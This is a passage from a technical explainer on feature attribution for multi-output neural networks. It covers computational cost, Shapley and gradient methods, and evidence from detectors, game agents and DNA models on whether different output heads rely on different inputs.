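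The bound can nearly be reached. Suppose f is ε higher than g for one rare person and ε lower for everyone else, and one measurement, unrelated to the others, identifies that person. The score of this measurement then differs between f and g by almost 2ε.

The paper's version of the bound uses the largest difference over all outputs, which for the blood network would mean comparing years with logits. Since the columns are separate, one can apply the bound to each column with its own ε and unit.

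The condition on ε is demanding because it concerns the largest disagreement rather than the average. Biccari and colleagues use the bound to interpret the similar attributions of their multi-output and single-output networks. They report each network's typical errors but not the largest gap between the two networks' predictions, so readers cannot calculate the bound for that comparison.

The bound also assumes that v handles unknown features by averaging predictions over realistic inputs. If v instead takes the missing values from a fixed baseline, it evaluates the models on mixtures such as one person's glucose with average values for everything else. Two models can agree on all real patients and still disagree on such mixtures, so ε would have to cover the mixtures as well.

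### The cost of gradients

The two ways to calculate a Jacobian fill in the attribution table in different directions. Forward-mode differentiation follows the effect of a small change in one input through the model. In the invented model at (1, 1), increasing x₁ at a rate of 1 raises 4x₁ at a rate of 4 and 2x₁x₂ at a rate of 2. The pass ends with slopes of 6 for f₁ and 0 for f₂. Both slopes are for x₁, so one forward pass gives one row of the table.

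Backpropagation, also called reverse mode, starts from one output and works back to the inputs. Starting from f₁, it finds both slopes in that output's column, 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Filling the whole table therefore takes one backward pass per output or one forward pass per input. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) gives the total computation as proportional to that of running the model, multiplied by the number of outputs, m, for backward passes or the number of inputs, n, for forward passes.

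Each pass requires fairly little computation. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, running a model and one differentiation pass in either mode takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model alone. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) gives an upper limit of four times for a backward pass. The modes differ more in memory. Backpropagation stores intermediate results from the whole model, so its memory use grows with the model's depth, while forward mode can discard them as it goes.

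The blood network has three outputs and up to 75 inputs, so three backward passes can replace up to 75 forward passes. When a model has many outputs and few inputs, forward mode needs fewer passes. The blog post *PyTorch Automatic Differentiation* reports times for an example with 16 inputs and 10,240 outputs. On a processor without a graphics card, forward mode took 0.6 milliseconds and reverse mode took 135 milliseconds. With the numbers of inputs and outputs swapped, forward mode took 139 milliseconds and reverse mode took 0.4 milliseconds.

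A language model has many inputs and many outputs. Suppose it chooses among 100,000 possible next tokens and the prompt has 100 tokens. Computing a column for every possible next token would take 100,000 backward passes. Forward mode at first appears to need even more passes, because the model represents each prompt token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the prompt contains 409,600 inputs.

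But people usually want one score per prompt token, not one per number. For gradient times input, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its 4,096 numbers. A single forward pass can calculate this sum for every output if it changes all 4,096 numbers at once, each in proportion to its value. The whole table therefore takes 100 forward passes, one per token. The same method works for integrated gradients at each point on the line.

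For longer prompts there is another shortcut. The logits of a language model are usually weighted sums of the features in its last hidden layer. If that layer has 4,096 features, then 4,096 backward passes give the attributions of the hidden features, and the head's weights turn these into attributions for all 100,000 logits:

φᵢ(fₖ) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · φᵢ(hⱼ)

This follows from the rule for weighted sums, so it also holds for integrated gradients and Shapley values. It does not hold for probabilities, because softmax is not a weighted sum.

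One backward pass can start from any weighted sum of the outputs, including the difference between two logits, so comparing two tokens doesn't require a separate attribution for every output.

Software can also run many passes together. In a small example in JAX's documentation, 128 backward passes took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.5 milliseconds as a batch. The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but the hardware does more of it at once.

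### The cost of Shapley values

Shapley sampling uses the same model runs to estimate the Shapley values for every output. It runs the model with different sets of known features, and each run returns all the outputs. For example, KernelExplainer accepts a model that returns a whole row of outputs for each input, according to SHAP's documentation.

The number of runs depends mainly on the number of features. The version of this method in RAPIDS, a collection of data-science libraries for graphics processors, defaults to 2n + 2,048 evaluations for each explained prediction, where n is the number of features. For 75 features this is 2,198. If the method averages each set of known features over 100 background samples, the model must make 219,800 predictions. Treating the three outputs of the blood network as separate problems would triple that to 659,400 without adding information.

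For the language model with a 100-token prompt, the default is 2,248 evaluations. With one baseline for the missing tokens, the model runs 2,248 times for all 100,000 outputs together, compared with about 225 million times if each output is calculated separately. The table below compares these counts with those for gradients, assuming one baseline and, for integrated gradients, 50 points on the line.

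| Method | 75 features, 3 outputs | 100 tokens, 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, backward passes | 3 | 100,000 |
| Gradient times input, forward passes | 75 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, backward passes | 150 | 5,000,000 |
| Integrated gradients, forward passes | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| Shapley sampling, model runs | 2,198 | 2,248 |

A pass that calculates slopes takes more computation than a plain run, so the counts are not exactly comparable. They also don't measure accuracy, and the sampled Shapley values are estimates.

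Ordinary Shapley values for different classes can be calculated from the same model runs. Noé and colleagues say their method has the advantage of explaining all classes in one calculation, while ordinary Shapley values need a separate calculation for each class. That need arises only in software that handles the classes one at a time.

Extra outputs still add work because the software has to store the results and estimate each column from them. The 2,248 runs produce about 225 million logits, or 0.9 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the finished table has 10 million entries. Recording the 4,096 hidden features instead of the logits reduces the stored results to about 37 megabytes, and the software can later compute any column of logit attributions using the head's weights.

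Some columns also need more runs than others. An output such as 3x₂, in which every feature has a fixed effect, is easier to estimate than one with many interactions, where what a feature adds depends on which others are present. At each step, Noé and colleagues sample the feature for which one more sample most reduces the uncertainty summed over all output coordinates. Their coordinates share a scale, but one would have to rescale the blood network's outputs first, because otherwise each column's weight in the sum would depend on its units.

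Sharing runs also helps when comparing two outputs. The errors in both columns come from the same sampled sets, so part of the error can cancel in the difference, an advantage that separate samples would not give.

DeepExplainer, which Biccari and colleagues used, runs a modified form of backpropagation from one output at a time, so its running time grows with the number of outputs. Like GradientExplainer, it can be set to explain only the top few outputs. According to SHAP's documentation, running time also grows in proportion to the number of background samples, while the error in the averages shrinks roughly with the square root of that number. Ten times as many samples therefore take ten times as long and reduce the error by a factor of about three.

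Limiting the outputs is common for image classifiers too. SHAP's notebook *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition* explains only the four most probable classes for each image and recommends 300 to 500 evaluations. Since every evaluation returns all class scores, the limit mainly reduces how much the user has to store and look at.

### Recent ways to lower the cost

Most recent work tries to get by with fewer model runs. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, use the fact that half of the information in v has no effect on the Shapley values. They compare each set S with its complement, the set of all features not in S:

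v_odd(S) = ½ · [v(S) − v(complement of S)]

The rest of v has the same value for a set and its complement. In that part, a feature's contribution to each set cancels its contribution to another set with the same weight in the Shapley formula, so this part adds nothing to the feature's Shapley value.

For output f₁ of the invented model, v_odd is −3 for the empty set, 2 for x₁ alone, −2 for x₂ alone and 3 for both. Feature x₁ adds 2 − (−3) = 5 if it comes first and 3 − (−2) = 5 if it comes second. With the original payoffs it added 4 and 6, so finding the 5 required averaging over both orders. Running the model on a set and its complement gives v_odd for every output at once.

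ShapleyOG combines this with adaptive sampling. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v_odd for sets not yet sampled and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, to the results so far. It then picks the pair of sets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

Rundel and colleagues tested it on 15 attribution problems with 13 to 111 features. On the 14 problems that allowed the full range of 256 to 8,192 evaluations, it had the lowest average error at every budget. It matched the accuracy of OddSHAP, the strongest competitor, with as few as half the evaluations. It was also 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, their earlier adaptive method, and about as accurate overall.

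Choosing the sets also takes time. With 111 features, it took less than a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger problems. ShapleyOG is therefore worth using when the model is slow to run. It gave the lowest error for the same total time if one evaluation took a tenth of a second or longer, while OddSHAP was faster at a hundredth of a second. A large language model may be slow enough to benefit, but the blood network is so small that it runs too quickly.

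Another approach trains a second model to predict the attributions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classifiers, using sampling to calculate reliable Shapley estimates for a set of training texts and then training a language model to reproduce them. The trained model returns one score per token for a new text in a single pass, without running the classifier on altered texts. With a wider final layer, it could return a score per token for every output.

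*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) already covers several outputs, with an explainer that learns Shapley values for each pair of a state and an action available to the agent. A flexible enough explainer recovers the exact values in principle for all states that the agent visits, but in practice the scores may not add up correctly. The method therefore spreads the remaining error equally over the features. This restores efficiency but can break the null player axiom, because a feature with no effect can receive part of the correction.

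ShapleyOG works with one payoff at a time. In a multi-output model, the most informative pair of sets for one output may not be the most informative for another, and choosing pairs separately for each output would lose the advantage of shared runs. Biccari and colleagues list as an open problem how to use correlations between outputs to improve sampling. Their theorem does not rule this out, because it restricts the exact scores, not the methods for estimating them. If age and MetSCORE respond to the same measurements, results for one could help in choosing which sets to try for the other.

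## Do different heads rely on different inputs? Evidence from trained models

The theorem of Biccari and colleagues gives every output its own column, but two columns can still be similar. If the blood network predicted both age and MetSCORE mainly from glucose, their columns would rank the measurements in nearly the same order, and a clinic could use one column for both outputs. Only experiments on trained models can show whether heads rely on different inputs.

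### Testing for a difference

Two columns of the attribution table can differ even when both heads rely on the same inputs. Most attributions for neural networks are estimates, so recalculating them with different background samples changes the scores slightly. Retraining the network from another random start changes them further. A difference between two heads is therefore evidence that they rely on different inputs only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs for one head. For example, if the age columns from two training runs had a rank correlation of 0.90, a correlation of 0.88 between the age and sex columns would be almost no evidence of this.

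Units and baselines can also create a difference between columns. Dividing each column by the sum of its absolute scores removes the units and leaves each feature's share. All heads need the same baseline. Suppose the age column uses the average patient as its baseline and the sex column uses the average woman. If a woman's creatinine is typical for her sex, it would score close to zero in the sex column even if the sex head relied on it heavily.

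Researchers often summarise the agreement between two columns with cosine similarity or Spearman rank correlation. Cosine similarity adds up the products of matching entries and divides by the product of the columns' Euclidean lengths, so it equals 1 if the columns are proportional. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Suppose three features have average absolute scores of 10, 2 and 1 for one output and 10, 1 and 2 for another. The cosine similarity is 104/105, or about 0.99, because the large first entry dominates it. The rank correlation is 0.5, because the second and third features have swapped places.

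Even a large and stable difference between columns could be an error of the attribution method. A deletion test can check this if it covers every head. One removes the features that score highest for one head, records the change in all heads, and then does the same with the features that score highest for the other head. With made-up numbers for the blood network, the results might be:

| Measurements removed | Average change in age | Average change in MetSCORE |
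|---|---|---|
| Top five for age | 12 years | 0.10 |
| Top five for MetSCORE | 4 years | 0.20 |

The first row alone shows little, because 12 years and 0.10 points have no common unit. Within each column the numbers are comparable. Removing the top five for age changes the age output three times as much as removing the top five for MetSCORE, but it changes the MetSCORE output only half as much. One ratio captures both comparisons:

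(12 × 0.20) / (4 × 0.10) = 6

Switching from years to months multiplies both numbers in the age column by 12, so the ratio stays at 6. The ratio would be 1 if both heads responded to the two groups of measurements in the same proportion. Removing five random measurements as well would show how much of the change would happen whichever measurements were removed. The same test works for any pair of heads, including one that predicts a value and one that predicts its uncertainty.

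### Age, metabolic risk and sex

The experiment of Biccari and colleagues suggests that the three outputs of the blood network depend on partly different measurements. They ranked the inputs for each output by average absolute score and named the leading ones:

| Output | Leading inputs | Cosine similarity, joint and separate networks | Rank correlation, joint and separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
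| Age | Albumin, erythrocyte sedimentation rate, glucose, anhydrosorbitol, 3-hydroxyisobutyrate, urea, LDL | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | Glucose, LDL, HDL | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | Red blood cell count, creatinine, urate, some lipid measurements | 0.974 | 0.864 |

The erythrocyte sedimentation rate is a marker of inflammation, and 3-hydroxyisobutyrate, a breakdown product of an amino acid, is linked to insulin resistance. Creatinine reflects muscle mass, which differs on average between men and women. The age and MetSCORE lists both include glucose and LDL, while the sex list shares no measurements with either.

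The lists make medical sense, but part of the difference follows from how the outputs are defined. A network that predicts MetSCORE well has to use the blood measurements that go into the score, which probably include glucose and cholesterol.

Biccari and colleagues also trained a separate network for each of the three outputs. The last two columns of the table compare each of these networks with the joint network on the same output, so they do not compare heads with each other. The 0.987 for age means that the joint network's importance scores for age closely match those of a network that predicts only age. Biccari and colleagues give no such figure for age against sex or age against MetSCORE.

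These figures still limit how much the shared trunk can have changed the angle between the age and sex columns. A cosine similarity of 0.987 corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees, and 0.974 to about 13 degrees, so the angle between the age and sex columns can differ by at most about 22 degrees between the joint network and the separate ones. For comparison, columns with nothing in common are 90 degrees apart. If the separate networks rely on very different measurements for age and sex, the joint network does too.

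The rank correlation between two networks that predict the same output is only 0.86 to 0.95, which also gives a rough idea of the noise. A correlation between heads would have to be well below that range to count as a difference. Some of the disagreement between the networks may come from joint training and some from random variation. Repeated training runs would separate the two, but Biccari and colleagues do not report any.

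Joint training had a small effect on the predictions. The average error for age was 6.35 years in the joint network and 6.10 in the separate one. For sex, the accuracies were 94.9 and 95.0 percent, respectively. In the plots, the joint network's scores are slightly less spread out, which Biccari and colleagues interpret as an effect of sharing parameters across tasks.

They did not remove measurements to see which outputs changed. Their code and data are public, so other researchers could run this test and compare the columns directly.

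### Class scores and box edges in object detectors

An object detector returns a class score and four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box. One might expect the class to depend on distinctive parts, such as a dog's face, and each edge to depend on the outline nearby. Several groups have made separate attribution maps for these outputs, marking the image regions that contribute to each.

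Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, use a form of gradient times input at an internal layer. The detector first turns the image into a stack of feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which covers the whole image. For a chosen output Y, the attribution map is

H = ReLU(Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) · Aₖ)

Here Φ smooths the slopes over neighbouring positions because the raw slopes are noisy. The multiplication is done separately at each position, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Y can be the class score or the position of one of the four edges, so each detection has five maps.

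In Zhao and Chan's examples, the map for the class score highlights the centre of the object, while the maps for the edges highlight its extent. For a zebra, its right-hand parts matter for the right edge. Zhao and Chan show these differences in pictures but do not measure them.

The contrast between centre and outline also depends on how Zhao and Chan draw the maps. In FCOS, the detector in many of their examples, an edge output is the distance from a reference point to that edge, so a higher value makes the box larger. ReLU keeps only the features that push the edge outwards, and these tend to lie at the ends of the object. When they instead kept the features that pull the edge inwards, the maps highlighted regions further inside. Ten people ranked four ways of drawing the edge maps, giving 200 responses. The outward version had the best average rank, 2.06, and the inward version the worst,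 3.01. These rankings show which maps people find helpful, but features that pull the edge inwards also affect where the detector puts it.

Their main tests concern only the confidence score. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with random values, starting with the most highlighted, and recorded how fast the score fell. A smaller area under this curve is better. The area was 72.7 for ODAM, 73.4 for D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image and gives one map for the whole detection, and 92.8 for Grad-CAM, which was designed for classifiers. The reverse test adds the highlighted pixels to an empty image, so a larger area is better. ODAM scored 50.3, D-RISE 43.4 and Grad-CAM 36.8. ODAM's lead over D-RISE was clear only in this second test.

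In a larger user study, 40 people ranked maps from four methods for 120 objects, which gave 1,200 responses. ODAM came first in 53.8 percent of them and D-RISE in 35.1 percent. These results support ODAM's maps for the confidence score, but they don't show that its edge maps identify the pixels that move the edges.

The edge maps can still suggest causes for errors. In one image, the detector misplaced the right edge of a surfboard, and the map for that edge highlighted a person's leg and the horizon. To confirm the explanation, one could remove the leg from the image and check whether the predicted edge moves.

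Gwon and Howell (2023), in *ODSmoothGrad*, measured where the edge maps lie. They averaged the gradient for each output over 20 copies of the image with random noise added, which gives clearer maps than a single gradient. They then divided the true shape of each object into thirds and calculated how much of the left edge's map fell in the left third and in the middle third. They did the same for the other edges. They report the results for two detectors as violin plots, which show the spread of the values, and describe the overlap with the matching thirds as significant.

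This supports the idea that each edge depends on nearby parts of the object, but the text gives no averages. The test also leaves out the class map, which would need to highlight a different region for the heads to differ. A map can highlight the expected region even when the detector doesn't rely on it, and Gwon and Howell did not check for this by removing pixels.

*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a test across heads. It used four gradient methods to explain the class and the four box edges of detections from three detectors. It then removed the highlighted pixels and tracked the class probability and the overlap between the new box and the original. Removing pixels can make other boxes appear or disappear, so one version of the test follows the same box throughout.

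In one comparison, they removed pixels in the order given by the edge maps and recorded the class probability, which is half of the test across heads. They used the result as a reference for judging merged maps, which combine the maps for several outputs, and drew no conclusion about whether the class and the edges depend on different pixels.

Their results for the merged maps depended on the method. For the detector EfficientDet-D0, they used guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The merged map then found the pixels behind the class probability better than the class map did. The class map did better when they used a version of guided backpropagation that averages over noisy copies of the image. Someone who tried only one of these methods could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the pixels behind the edges also matter for the class.

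The edge maps also failed for one detector, Faster R-CNN. Removing the pixels they highlighted had too little effect, and Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that these maps do not faithfully explain the detector's boxes. A difference between its class and edge maps would therefore be weak evidence about the detector itself.

Visible differences between the maps for different edges also varied with the trunk. With a VGG16 trunk, the map for the top edge highlighted the upper half of the box, and the map for the bottom edge highlighted the lower half. Padmanabhan and colleagues, who checked 10 random images, did not see this with the other trunks. Their study with 52 people compared attribution methods and ways of displaying several objects, not the detector's outputs.

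### Policy and value heads in game-playing agents

Agents that learn from rewards often have one network with two heads. The policy head gives a logit for each action, and the value head predicts future reward. The early work on explaining the two heads separately used Atari games.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured the change in both heads. If zₐ is the logit for action a, V is the predicted value, and a prime marks the result after blurring, their scores for a region are

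S_policy = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

S_value = ½ (V − V′)²

This procedure resembles a deletion test across heads, because the same blur affects both outputs. Greydanus and colleagues coloured the policy map blue and the value map red and compared them by eye, although they could have put the two scores on a common scale and compared them region by region. They conclude that the important regions for the two heads are generally "very different".

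In Breakout, for instance, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The value map highlighted a corner where the agent could dig a tunnel through the wall, while the policy map highlighted the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, a target appeared first in the policy map, then in the value map when the agent was about to hit it. These patterns are plausible, since the next move depends on where the ball is and future points depend on which bricks remain. But they come from selected frames and videos, without a measure of how often or how strongly the maps differ.

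The formula for the policy score can also exaggerate a region's importance. The score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits, so if blurring a region raises all six of an agent's logits by 1, the score is 3 even though the probabilities stay the same. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps were sharper. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) uses the same formula with probabilities, which removes this problem.

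The agent in that paper has attention heads in its trunk, which select parts of the screen for later layers. One attention head affected the policy more, and another affected the value more. Maps made by blurring different places in a frame also differed between the two outputs. In one example, the policy map followed the path the agent was about to take, while the value map covered possible paths further ahead. Each map describes a single moment, because the agent ran for more than 200 frames and only the last one was blurred.

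Greydanus and colleagues checked their policy maps in a case with a known answer. They added a few pixels at the top of the screen that showed which move an expert agent preferred, and trained new agents to copy the expert. The maps highlighted these pixels in all three games. The maps looked clearly different for control agents, which saw random values in those pixels. In a survey of 31 students, 35.5 percent judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy after watching it play. The figure rose to 58.1 percent when they also saw the maps. Because the agents learned to predict the expert's moves, the test supports the policy maps but provides little evidence about the value maps.

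The agents in the main experiments also had a memory of earlier frames. Blurring the ball in the current frame does not remove what the network has stored about the ball's path, so the ball may get a low score even if both heads depend on it. In Pong, the policy map at one point highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues explain this by saying that the ball and the opponent move predictably, so the agent does not need to track them in every frame.

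Some agents have no separate value head. They predict the future reward for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each of these outputs mixes the value of the situation with the value of the action. Suppose an agent predicts 5 points for moving left and 4 for moving right, and blurring a region lowers both by 2. The attribution for "left" will be large, although left is still ahead by 1 point and the agent still chooses it. The two effects can be separated by computing attributions for the average of the predictions, which reflects the situation's value, and for their difference, which determines the choice.

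### Profile and count heads in DNA models

The best evidence that heads rely on different inputs comes from models that take a DNA sequence as input. Many of these models use two heads to predict a laboratory measurement along the sequence. A count head predicts the total signal, and a profile head predicts how that signal is distributed over positions. BPNet, an influential early example, predicts where proteins bind to DNA.

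He and Danko (2024), in *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling*, trained the model CLIPNET on data from the cells of 58 people. Its two heads predict where cells start copying a gene into RNA and how often, based on 1,000 letters of DNA. He and Danko calculated separate attributions for the two heads with DeepSHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer.

The two sets of attributions highlighted different short patterns in the DNA. The most important patterns for the profile were those close to the start site, such as the TATA box, which help position the cell's copying machinery. Most of the important patterns for the total were binding sites for activators, proteins that increase a gene's activity. However, the TATA box also contributed to the total, and activator sites also contributed to the profile.

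He and Danko then tested how changing the DNA affected both heads. In 5,000 randomly chosen regulatory regions, they replaced each stretch of 10 letters in turn with a random sequence, from 200 letters before the main start site to 200 after it. The profile changed most when they replaced the start site itself, and it also changed strongly when they replaced the DNA about 25 letters before or after it. The total changed most when they replaced the DNA about 50 letters before the start site, and changes there affected the total more than the profile.

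A difference in units can't explain this result, because the most important position for one head is not the most important for the other. The experiment also doesn't depend on DeepSHAP, since He and Danko replaced every stretch in the range, not just the high-scoring ones. CLIPNET combines nine networks trained with different parts of the genome held out, so readers can check how much the attributions vary between training runs.

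A more detailed experiment on the TATA box shows that two heads can depend on the same input in different ways. He and Danko replaced its eight letters with random sequences and varied the share of the letters G and C. The higher this share, the more the profile changed. Any replacement strongly affected the total, regardless of the share of G and C. Deleting the TATA box would show that both heads depend on it, but not that the profile needs only a stretch rich in A and T while the total needs something close to the exact pattern.

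Differences between these heads are real, but they partly reflect the model's design, including how the researchers split the signal into two outputs. The training loss for the profile is based on cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the signal. A DNA pattern that doubles the signal at every position therefore changes the total but not the profile loss. The count head also averages the trunk's features over all positions before making its prediction.

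In *ChromBPNet* (2025), Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues traced a difference between heads to the laboratory method. Their models predict how accessible each part of the DNA is to proteins. ATAC-seq, a common way to measure this, uses the enzyme Tn5 to cut accessible DNA and counts the cuts at each position. Tn5 cuts some sequences more readily than others, even when they are equally accessible.

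They first trained an expanded version of BPNet without correcting for this and compared the attributions for its two heads over 30,000 accessible regions. The count head's scores highlighted the binding sites of proteins known to affect accessibility. The profile head's scores highlighted several patterns that matched no known protein but closely resembled the sequences Tn5 preferentially cuts.

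To check this explanation, Pampari and colleagues trained another model only on inaccessible DNA, where Tn5's preferences should account for much of the pattern. In accessible regions, this model predicted the shape of the signal quite well but not the total (the correlation between predicted and measured totals was −0.16). They also inserted Tn5's preferred sequences into random DNA and found that each changed the predicted profile in its own way.

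ChromBPNet combines this model of the enzyme with a second network that learns what the enzyme does not explain. When Pampari and colleagues used only the second network, the Tn5 patterns disappeared from the profile scores. The remaining patterns were consistent with those in the count head's scores, which the correction did not affect. The most striking difference between the two heads therefore came from the enzyme.

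The result depends on the data as well as the model. DNase-seq, which measures accessibility with a different enzyme, gave similar patterns for both heads even before the correction, except for one enzyme pattern that appeared only in the profile scores. In inaccessible DNA, the model of Tn5 predicted the totals with a correlation of 0.60. The enzyme's lack of influence on the total was therefore shown only for accessible regions and may not hold elsewhere.

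Separate columns were also useful in this case because attributions for the count head alone would not have revealed the problem with the profile head. Later studies vary in which heads they explain. *The nascent transcriptome delineates the regulatory landscape in human health and disease* calculates scores for both heads of models trained on 16 samples. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, which applies ChromBPNet to many cell types, calculates them only for the predicted total. Those scores may be enough to find the proteins that make DNA accessible, but they don't show what the profile head depends on.

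### When the map for one output is misleading

A comparison between heads can't be more reliable than the attributions it compares. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents that relied on attribution maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some typical claims using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or alter the score.

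The maps highlight tunnels in Breakout, but this does not show that agents have learned to aim at tunnels in general, as had been claimed. If they had learned this, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. The pattern changed when Atrey and colleagues shifted and mirrored the bricks. It became weaker when they shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right, so the highlighting depended on the location as well as the tunnel.

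Another test used Amidar, a game in which the player has to avoid enemies. Enemies seemed to stand out more in the maps when they were close to the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no clear relationship. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect. Any comparison of heads by eye, including one based on the blue and red maps of Greydanus and colleagues, could similarly suggest patterns that disappear when measured.

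Maps can also look similar when the agent behaves differently. In another experiment on Amidar, Atrey and colleagues changed the score shown on the screen, for instance by resetting it to zero or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, and the size of the drop depended on the change, but the maps for the score area stayed much the same.

Some attribution methods produce maps that hardly depend on the model. To detect this, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and check whether the map changes. Huber and colleagues applied this check to five methods for Atari agents, and Zhao and Chan show an example for ODAM. In a model with several heads, one could randomise the weights of a single head. If that head's map stays the same, the method does not reflect what the head has learned, so similar maps for two heads are not evidence that they rely on the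 same inputs.

Deletion evidence answers part of this objection. If blurring a region changes the predicted value but not the policy, then the value head responds to that region and the policy head does not, at least for that change, whether or not an attribution map showed it. For the same reason, errors in DeepSHAP cannot explain the difference that He and Danko measured between CLIPNET's heads.

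A deletion test does not show which property of the region matters. Blurring a tunnel also blurs the bricks around it, and separating their effects requires other experiments, such as shifting the bricks. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data. A game never produces a screen with one blurred patch, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its behavior in normal play. Substituting random DNA is a milder change, because any order of letters is a possible sequence, though it can introduce new binding sites. He and Danko reduce this risk by averaging over thousands of regions.

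## Class probabilities, which must add up to one

A deletion test can change one output of a network without changing the others, unless the outputs are class probabilities. These must add up to one, so changing one changes at least one other.

Softmax creates this link by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive what this does to the slopes. In the notation used so far, the slope of the probability of class k is

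∂pₖ/∂xᵢ = pₖ · (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The sum runs over all classes, so the slope of one probability depends on the slope of every logit. A feature raises pₖ if it raises the logit zₖ by more than it raises the logits on average, weighting each class by its probability.

The probabilities add up to 1 for every input. When their sum is the target, it never changes, so every feature gets a score of 0. By the rule for weighted sums, this score is also the total of the feature's scores for the separate probabilities, so each row of a table of probability attributions adds up to zero, unlike the rows of a table of logit attributions. Software that silently sums the outputs before taking the gradient will also return only zeros for a softmax classifier, apart from rounding errors.

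### Logits, probabilities and contrasts

Suppose a classifier has three classes and all its logits are 0 at the baseline. Feature A adds 2 to all three logits, and feature B adds 1 to the first. With both features known, the logits are 3, 2 and 2. The first probability rises from 0.333 to 0.576, and the other two fall to 0.212 each. The Shapley values for three possible targets are:

| Target | A | B |
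|---|---|---|
| First logit, z₁ | 2 | 1 |
| First probability, p₁ | 0 | 0.243 |
| Difference between two logits, z₁ − z₂ | 0 | 1 |

The logit ranks A first, but softmax cancels what A adds to all logits alike, so B alone changes the prediction.

Lerma and Lucas point out that this makes logit attributions partly arbitrary. If someone adds the same function of the input to every logit of a trained network, the new network makes the same predictions but can have completely different logit attributions. Training does not prevent this, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas treat the use of logits as a weakness of attribution methods in another paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023).

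The difference between two logits, which shows why the model favours one class over another, is called a contrast. Probabilities are closely related to contrasts, because the formula for the slope can also be written as

∂pₖ/∂xᵢ = pₖ · Σⱼ pⱼ · (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ − ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The slope of a probability thus combines the contrasts with all other classes, and the most likely competitors get the most weight. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) applies this to Grad-CAM, which makes its maps from slopes at an internal layer. In one photo of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the map for the cat's logit wrongly highlights the dog. The map for the cat's probability removes the dog by subtracting the maps for other classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also found that starting from the softmax output better explains why a model prefers one class to the others. The reviewers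 corrected parts of the original method and got good results with vision transformers too.

Probabilities have their own disadvantage, since they flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose two features each add 3 to the first of three equal logits, which raises p₁ from 0.333 to 0.995. Gradient times input gives each feature only about 0.015, because the slope at the input is almost zero. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.33, since it also counts what a feature adds when the other is unknown. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, but for this reason they make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM that use the slope at a single point.

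They also suggest the logarithm of the probability as a target. In their tests with Grad-CAM, the maps for probabilities and log-probabilities were hard to tell apart. The slope of log pₖ is the slope of pₖ divided by pₖ. At a single point, this divisor is the same for every feature, so the two targets rank the features in the same order.

A contrast between two logits avoids both problems. Anything a feature adds equally to all logits cancels out, and the contrast does not flatten out as the model becomes more certain. But the analyst must choose the competing class, and the scores don't measure effects on the remaining classes. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the third logit lowers p₁ and p₂ by the same proportion, but its score for z₁ − z₂ is 0. This feature matters when explaining why the model chose class 1 at all, so the probability or its logarithm is a better target for that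 question.

### Shapley compositions

A model with three classes has three pairs of classes to contrast, and a model with ten has 45. Noé and colleagues combine all of a feature's contrasts into one object, the Shapley composition, which has the form of a probability distribution. They object to separate attributions for each class because these don't reflect that only the ratios between probabilities matter. Adding such attributions to the baseline one feature at a time can also produce invalid intermediate distributions, such as one with a negative probability.

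One method uses Aitchison geometry, which defines addition and scaling for probability distributions. Statisticians developed this geometry for data that describe shares of a whole, such as the chemical make-up of a rock.

- To add two distributions, multiply them class by class and rescale the products so that they sum to 1. Adding (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to itself gives the products 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which become (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). The first class was twice as likely as the second and is now four times as likely.
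- To scale a distribution by a number α, raise each probability to the power α and rescale. Scaling by 2 gives the same result as adding the distribution to itself.

The uniform distribution acts as zero, because adding it changes nothing. Bayes' rule, for example, uses this kind of addition to combine the prior and the likelihood into the posterior.

Since addition multiplies ratios, it simply adds their logarithms. A log-ratio map uses this to turn distributions into ordinary vectors. For three classes, Noé and colleagues use

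u₁ = (1/√2) · log(p₁/p₂)

u₂ = √(2/3) · log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃)

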